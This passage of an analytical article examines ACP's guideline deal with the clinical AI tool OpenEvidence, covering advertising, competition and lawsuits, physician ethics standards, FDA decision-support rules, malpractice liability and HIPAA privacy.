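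The rules for ACP's committee don't forbid this, and ACP can't claim to be free of advertising because *Annals* carries it. If OpenEvidence pays ACP a licence fee, some drug advertising money will also reach ACP that way and could help pay for future guidelines.

ACP could reasonably ask OpenEvidence not to show ads for a drug with any answer that cites an ACP guideline about that drug. Singh and Mello want professional organisations to help oversee advertising in these tools, and a society has the most leverage before it signs an agreement. ACP's headline and subtitle don't mention advertising, so they don't show whether ACP asked for this.

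### Why OpenEvidence gives hospitals the tool free

OpenEvidence grew by going directly to doctors, who could sign up without paying or connecting the tool to patient records. Sacra says this spared the company the long process of selling to hospitals. By December 2026, when OpenEvidence offered every US hospital a free connection to the hospital's patient records, many hospital doctors were already using the tool.

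OpenEvidence also has free rivals, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. Vera Health, a smaller competitor, raised $28.5 million in October and has more than 800,000 clinicians using its search engine, according to *Vera Health Raises $28.5M for Clinical AI Search Engine* (Pennic, 2026). When doctors can switch between free tools in seconds, a place inside the record system is valuable. Doctors tend to use whatever is already on the screen, and a hospital that has connected one tool and trained its staff will be slow to replace it.

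The free offer also puts pressure on companies that charge for similar tools. A hospital that pays for UpToDate will have to explain to its finance department why it needs UpToDate as well as OpenEvidence. UpToDate could cut its price, but it can't become free without another source of income.

OpenEvidence can afford the offer if the connection leads doctors to ask more questions and advertisers pay to appear beside them. Before accepting, hospitals should find out whether ads will appear inside the record system and whether anything in a patient's record can affect the ads a doctor sees. Ads would be much easier to target with a diagnosis than with a typed question. If a hospital insists on a version without ads, OpenEvidence will have to cover that hospital's use with revenue from elsewhere or eventually charge the hospital.

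### The dispute with Doximity

Doximity, the doctors' network, competes with OpenEvidence for advertisers and has annual revenue of about $570 million. In 2025 OpenEvidence expanded further into Doximity's business. It launched Visits, which drafts notes from a consultation, in August and a secure service for phoning patients in December, according to Asplund.

By then OpenEvidence had already sued Doximity, in June 2025, accusing it of trying to get OpenEvidence's "crown jewel" source code, according to the case timeline in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. The accusations in the case included corporate espionage and impersonating doctors. OpenEvidence checks that users are clinicians, so a competitor would have had to get past that check to study the tool from the inside.

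In September Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition". It also countersued, accusing OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*. In November two rivals told the court that OpenEvidence was waging a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation" against competitors.

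OpenEvidence sued three competitors in 2025. It accused one of them, Veracity Health, of breaking its terms of service to extract information from the AI. The two companies settled in October, leaving only one of the three lawsuits open, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Three lawsuits in a year could mean that rivals were copying the tool, that OpenEvidence was quick to sue, or both.

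Doximity and OpenEvidence settled their legal dispute in October 2026, two weeks before the date on ACP's announcement (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). They apparently haven't disclosed the terms. A settlement doesn't establish that either side's accusations were true. Doctors and medical societies would probably have learned the most from a trial of Doximity's false advertising claim, because the court would have had to compare OpenEvidence's statements about itself with its own records.

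## Who is responsible when an answer is wrong or patient data are exposed?

On 31 August, about two months before it announced the OpenEvidence agreement, ACP announced a position paper by Matthew DeCamp and colleagues that sets ethical standards for doctors who use AI (ACP, 2026). RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that 200 AI ethics guidelines and 17 consensus statements already existed worldwide. But most of this advice concerned how institutions should govern algorithms, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), and ACP wanted to establish what an individual doctor owes an individual patient.

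Most of the duties in the paper fall on doctors. They should treat an AI answer as one input to their own judgment, be ready to explain what the tool does and whether it applies to the patient, and keep the skills they need to notice when it is wrong. ACP considers the loss of those skills an ethical problem, because patients get hurt when the software makes a mistake and the doctor can't tell. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that ACP also argues that AI can't be accountable to patients, which leaves the doctor accountable.

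ACP wants hospitals and clinics to oversee each AI tool for as long as they use it, with stricter requirements where the clinical risk is higher. It doesn't want them to use the time AI saves to make doctors see more patients. It also wants each model to have a standardised label that summarises its basic features for doctors and patients. ACP says AI that acts on its own should be rare, make only simple, low-risk decisions, and always allow a clinician to step in.

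ACP leaves the details of telling patients about AI to the doctor's judgment but advises "erring on the side of disclosure". Its main example is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. It is harder to decide what to disclose about a tool like OpenEvidence. Doctors don't usually tell patients that they looked up a dose in a reference book, and few patients would want them to, but a patient has a better claim to know if the software has read her record and suggested her treatment.

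ACP joined a public argument about AI and malpractice a month later. On 29 September Kennedy, the health secretary, said at a summit in Washington that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He also said that, according to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, doctors now commit malpractice if they make a diagnosis or write a prescription and haven't consulted AI. ACP, the AMA and four other physician organisations replied with a joint statement, which ACP's website dates to 1 October in ACP's *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). (It came out on 30 September, according to Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*.)

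The six organisations said that such claims risk undermining patients' trust. They also set out principles that a company could accept without changing its product: that physicians "take responsibility for the care they provide", and that patient safety, physicians' expertise and "the humanity of clinical practice" must guide how people develop and use AI.

In June 2026, AMA delegates adopted a policy that AI decision support should show its sources and grade its evidence, according to AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The AMA also plans to work with specialty societies, regulators and AI developers to develop standards for attributing evidence. On 29 October, a week before the date on ACP's OpenEvidence announcement, the AMA published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems, Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA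 lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

### Does OpenEvidence meet these standards?

| Standard | What is known about OpenEvidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Show sources and grade the evidence (AMA) | Answers have citations, and EvidenceGrade adds a letter | Yes, though the accuracy of the grades is unclear |
| Keep the decision with the doctor (ACP) | The tool answers questions and leaves the decision to the clinician | Yes |
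| Give each model a standardised label (ACP) | The company has outlined its system but keeps the details secret | Partly at best |
| Oversee the tool locally (ACP) | A hospital can do this for its own installation, but hardly for personal accounts | Depends on the account |
| Err towards telling patients (ACP) | This is up to each doctor | Can't be determined |
| Find and reduce bias (ACP) | A small test found that answers relied heavily on US sources | Can't be determined |
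| Protect doctors' skills (ACP) | No published test has measured the effect | Can't be determined |

The label would be the easiest gap to close. OpenEvidence could say which populations its tests covered, how recent its documents are and where its answers tend to fail, without revealing source code. The standards in the last three rows depend partly on how doctors behave, so OpenEvidence could not meet them alone.

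ACP was in a good position to write its own standards into the contract. It could have asked for a label, or for regular reports on mistakes in answers that cite ACP. The headline and subtitle of its announcement don't show whether it did.

### When is decision support software a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Software that qualifies doesn't need FDA review before it goes on sale. The developer is usually the first to judge whether its product qualifies.

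| Criterion | How it applies to OpenEvidence |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Written answers from the literature fit, but reading a scan or a heart tracing would not |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient data, studies and guidelines | Fits |
| It supports a health professional's decisions | Fits as long as the users are professionals |
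| It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | Open to argument |

The third criterion gives OpenEvidence a good reason to check that its users are clinicians. Software that advises patients is generally a device, according to CITI Program, a training provider. Software that answers a question about a mammogram could therefore fall outside FDA regulation when the user is a doctor but not when the user is the patient, even if the answer is the same.

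The statute's fourth criterion also requires that the developer not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software's recommendation when deciding about an individual patient. Congress assumed that a professional who can see the reasons for a recommendation can also reject it. That assumption worked well for older software with a visible rule, such as "this patient takes warfarin, and this antibiotic interacts with warfarin". A language model has no such rule to display. OpenEvidence can show the documents it gave the model, but not why the model reported one sentence from a guideline and left out the next.

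FDA revised its guidance on the four criteria on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, found no fundamental shift towards deregulation because FDA kept many of its existing policies. One change helps developers, though. In its 2022 guidance, FDA treated software that gives a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

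FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. They also point out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, although Makary presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. Language model developers therefore have to work out for themselves how it applies to software that writes a new answer each time.

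A company can also lose the exemption through what it claims about its product. For example, software may come under FDA oversight if its maker promotes it for time-critical decisions, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. A doctor with a patient in cardiac arrest can't stop to check a reference. OpenEvidence's use inside patient records raises a similar concern, because an answer about one patient's drugs and test results looks more like an instruction than a literature summary does.

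The FDA has apparently not said publicly whether it considers OpenEvidence a device. The ordinary version of the tool looks safely outside the definition on the first three criteria. The company's best argument on the fourth is that the tool cites its sources.

### Are citations enough for a doctor in a hurry?

The legal test concerns what the software enables the doctor to do, whether or not she does it. OpenEvidence could meet it by providing working links to the right passages even if nobody clicked on them, but the links improve safety only if doctors use them.

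If an answer had six citations and each took a minute to open and compare with the text, checking them all would take six minutes. The family doctors in Ely's study spent less than two minutes on average on an entire search. Most of the doctors NBC News interviewed open sources only when an answer surprises them, and an answer that leaves out an exception rarely looks surprising.

FDA has discussed this problem under the name automation bias, as the law firm Cooley describes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The tool could print the guideline's own recommendation next to the summary, along with the list of patients the guideline excludes. This would be more useful than a warning to check every source, which would do little to reduce the bias. ACP's mammography exclusions take up only a sentence or two, so a doctor could compare them with the patient in a few seconds. OpenEvidence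 would need a licence to copy that text.

### Who is liable when an answer leaves out an exception?

In a hypothetical case, a 44-year-old woman had high-dose chest radiation for lymphoma at 17. Her internist asks OpenEvidence whether women in their forties need mammograms. The tool correctly reports ACP's advice to discuss screening and let the woman choose, but omits that the advice doesn't cover women with her history. The internist doesn't ask about earlier cancers. The two of them discuss false alarms, and the patient decides to wait. At 46 she learns she has advanced breast cancer. Specialist guidelines generally advise yearly scans from a much younger age for women like her.

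To win a malpractice case, she would have to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby injured her. The duty is clear, since she was the doctor's patient. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done, and lawyers on both sides usually call expert witnesses to say what that was.

**The physician** is the most likely of the four to be liable. An expert would probably testify that a careful internist asks about previous cancer and chest radiation before discussing mammograms, whatever the software says. Pointing out that the answer came from a well-known tool would be a weak defence. Littrell reports that Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said a doctor who follows an AI recommendation that departs from the standard of care, with a bad result, has "by definition"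 violated that standard.

Legal scholars had reached a similar view before OpenEvidence existed. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that doctors are generally safe if they follow the standard of care, even when an AI's unusual advice would have led to a better outcome. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which is how doctors in the small studies of OpenEvidence mostly used it.

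It also makes Altman's reported claim to Kennedy look premature. Apparently no American court has held that a doctor committed malpractice by failing to consult a language model. That could change once most careful doctors consult one, because the standard of care follows what they do. Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, but "piecemeal".

ACP's statement could itself be used as evidence. Michelle Mello's *Of Swords and Shields* (2001) examined how patients use guidelines to attack a doctor's care and doctors use them to defend it. In many courts, a lawyer can read passages from a guideline to the jury once an expert has established that it is a reliable authority. The jury may find the guideline persuasive but doesn't have to treat it as the standard of care. In this case, the patient's lawyer would read out the exclusion for chest radiation and ask why the doctor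 hadn't checked it.

The guideline would help the doctor if the patient had been at average risk. Her lawyer could cite the Task Force, which recommends mammograms from age 40, and the doctor could cite ACP. In many states, a doctor isn't negligent merely for choosing one of two approaches if a respectable group of doctors accepts it. A note in the record that the doctor and patient had discussed the choice would help a lot, since ACP recommends that discussion.

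The patient must still prove that the delay harmed her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 in 100 women like her survive this cancer if doctors find it early, and 70 in 100 if they find it late. Of the 30 who die after a late diagnosis, 10 would have died anyway. If she dies, the chance that the delay was responsible is 20 in 30, or about 67%, which meets the usual test of "more likely than not". If only 80 in 100 survived with early diagnosis, the chance would be 10 in 30, or about 33%, and her family would fail that test. Courts in some states would still award them part of the damages for the lost chance of survival.

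A **hospital** is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. The patient could also claim that the hospital itself was negligent in choosing, installing or monitoring the tool. That claim would be stronger if the hospital had connected OpenEvidence to her record, which included a note of her radiotherapy, but had never tested whether the software could find such notes. Federal and state rules may also hold hospitals responsible for discrimination by algorithms, according to epocrates.

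The patient could argue that OpenEvidence was negligent or that its software is a defective product. Both arguments are less certain than the claim against the doctor. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might count as a product.

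OpenEvidence supplies information, as a publisher does, but it also writes the answer. The mushroom publisher printed another person's mistake, whereas ACP's text was right and OpenEvidence's software left out the exception. The company would probably reply that it supplies information to trained professionals, who are responsible for applying it. Courts accept a similar argument in many drug cases, where the manufacturer has to warn the doctor instead of the patient. The company's terms of use might limit what the doctor can claim from it, but the patient never agreed to them.

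Staying outside FDA regulation could leave OpenEvidence more exposed to lawsuits. The FDA's full approval of a high-risk device protects its manufacturer from many lawsuits under state law. Software that isn't a device avoids FDA review but doesn't get that protection.

**ACP.** A claim against ACP would be the weakest, because its statement contained the exception. But in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court held an association that set standards for blood banks liable to a man who had contracted HIV from a transfusion, for negligently failing to recommend a screening test. Blood banks had little choice but to follow that association's standards, whereas doctors are free to depart from ACP's. ACP would be more exposed to liability if it had approved the answer, or had known that the tool kept omitting this exception and done nothing, so if it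 asks for reports of mistakes, it should be ready to act on them.

No court appears to have decided a case in which a doctor relied on an answer from OpenEvidence or a similar tool. If such a case goes to trial, the tool's records could be important evidence of what the doctor typed, what the answer left out and whether she opened the source. Someone would have to keep the original answer, because OpenEvidence changes its software often and asking the question again might produce a better one.

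### Should doctors have a liability shield?

Contracts can change who pays. An indemnification clause is a promise to cover another party's losses, so a hospital that signs one in a software company's favour may have to pay the company's legal bills after a mistake. Bruce reports that the AMA's framework targets such clauses in AI companies' contracts. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues everyone involved must answer for their own part.

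Doctors also want a liability shield for AI mistakes (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, 2026). They have a case, because a doctor can't inspect the model or know how often it omits an exception to the guidance. She may also have little choice about using it if her hospital has built it into the record system. In an AMA survey that Littrell cites, physicians named clear liability rules as one of their top regulatory priorities.

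But in the invented case, only the doctor could have asked the patient about her radiation. A complete shield from liability would remove one reason to ask, and if the patient couldn't recover damages from OpenEvidence either, she would get no compensation. A narrower rule would be fairer. It could protect a doctor who was misled despite making the checks a careful colleague would make, while letting the patient sue the developer. That would also give the developer, which can fix the software, a financial reason to do so.

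### What happens to patient details in a question?

Doctors can expose patient information even when the answer is right. The main federal laws on health privacy are the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the HITECH Act, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026). HIPAA covers insurers and most hospitals and doctors, but not everyone who holds medical information. A software company usually becomes subject to it as a "business associate" by handling identifiable patient information for a hospital or practice.

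The two sides must then sign a business associate agreement, which limits what the company may do with the information and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. Under HITECH, the government can also penalise the company directly. Without an agreement, a doctor who pastes a patient's notes into the tool may be breaking the law even if nobody else sees them.

A doctor can avoid much of this by leaving out anything that identifies the patient. HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification. One is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying the patient is very small. The other is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most location details smaller than a state, and dates more precise than a year. The person removing them must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains.

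A doctor could ask "44-year-old woman, chest radiation for lymphoma at 17, does she need a mammogram?" without including any of the 18 identifiers. If the doctor adds the patient's date of birth or the day of her appointment, the question is no longer de-identified. A question about a rare disease could identify a patient without her name if she is the only person in the state who has it. Most questions to OpenEvidence don't need identifying details, but a doctor in a hurry may paste in a whole clinic note instead of typing a summary.

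OpenEvidence's hospital version comes with an institutional business associate agreement, according to Pennic. The hospital can negotiate the agreement's terms, control who has access to the tool and review how staff use it. A doctor with a personal account has to check whether she has an agreement with the company and whether it covers patient information. She can sign one for a practice she owns, but she usually can't sign for a hospital that employs her, and the hospital may not know she uses the tool.

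If the software is connected to patient records, it can use details that the doctor never typed, so the hospital's contract matters more. Since its 2024 policy paper, summarised in ACP's *Quick Look*, ACP has wanted AI tools to protect patient privacy and clinical data. A hospital should find out which parts of the record leave its systems, how long the company keeps them, and whether the company may train its models on them.

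It should also check whether the agreement lets OpenEvidence de-identify the data for its own use. HIPAA doesn't cover properly de-identified data, so the company could then study the questions, share patterns with medical societies or use them to plan advertising. Some of these uses could improve guidelines, but patients probably wouldn't expect their doctors' questions to be used in any of these ways. Doctors would also find it hard to follow ACP's advice to err towards disclosure if they didn't know about these uses.

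If OpenEvidence exposed identifiable data that it held for a hospital, it would have to notify the hospital. The hospital would generally have to tell the patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. The federal government could fine either of them. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, but courts in some states let them sue for negligence and use HIPAA's rules as evidence of how carefully the hospital or company should have protected their data.
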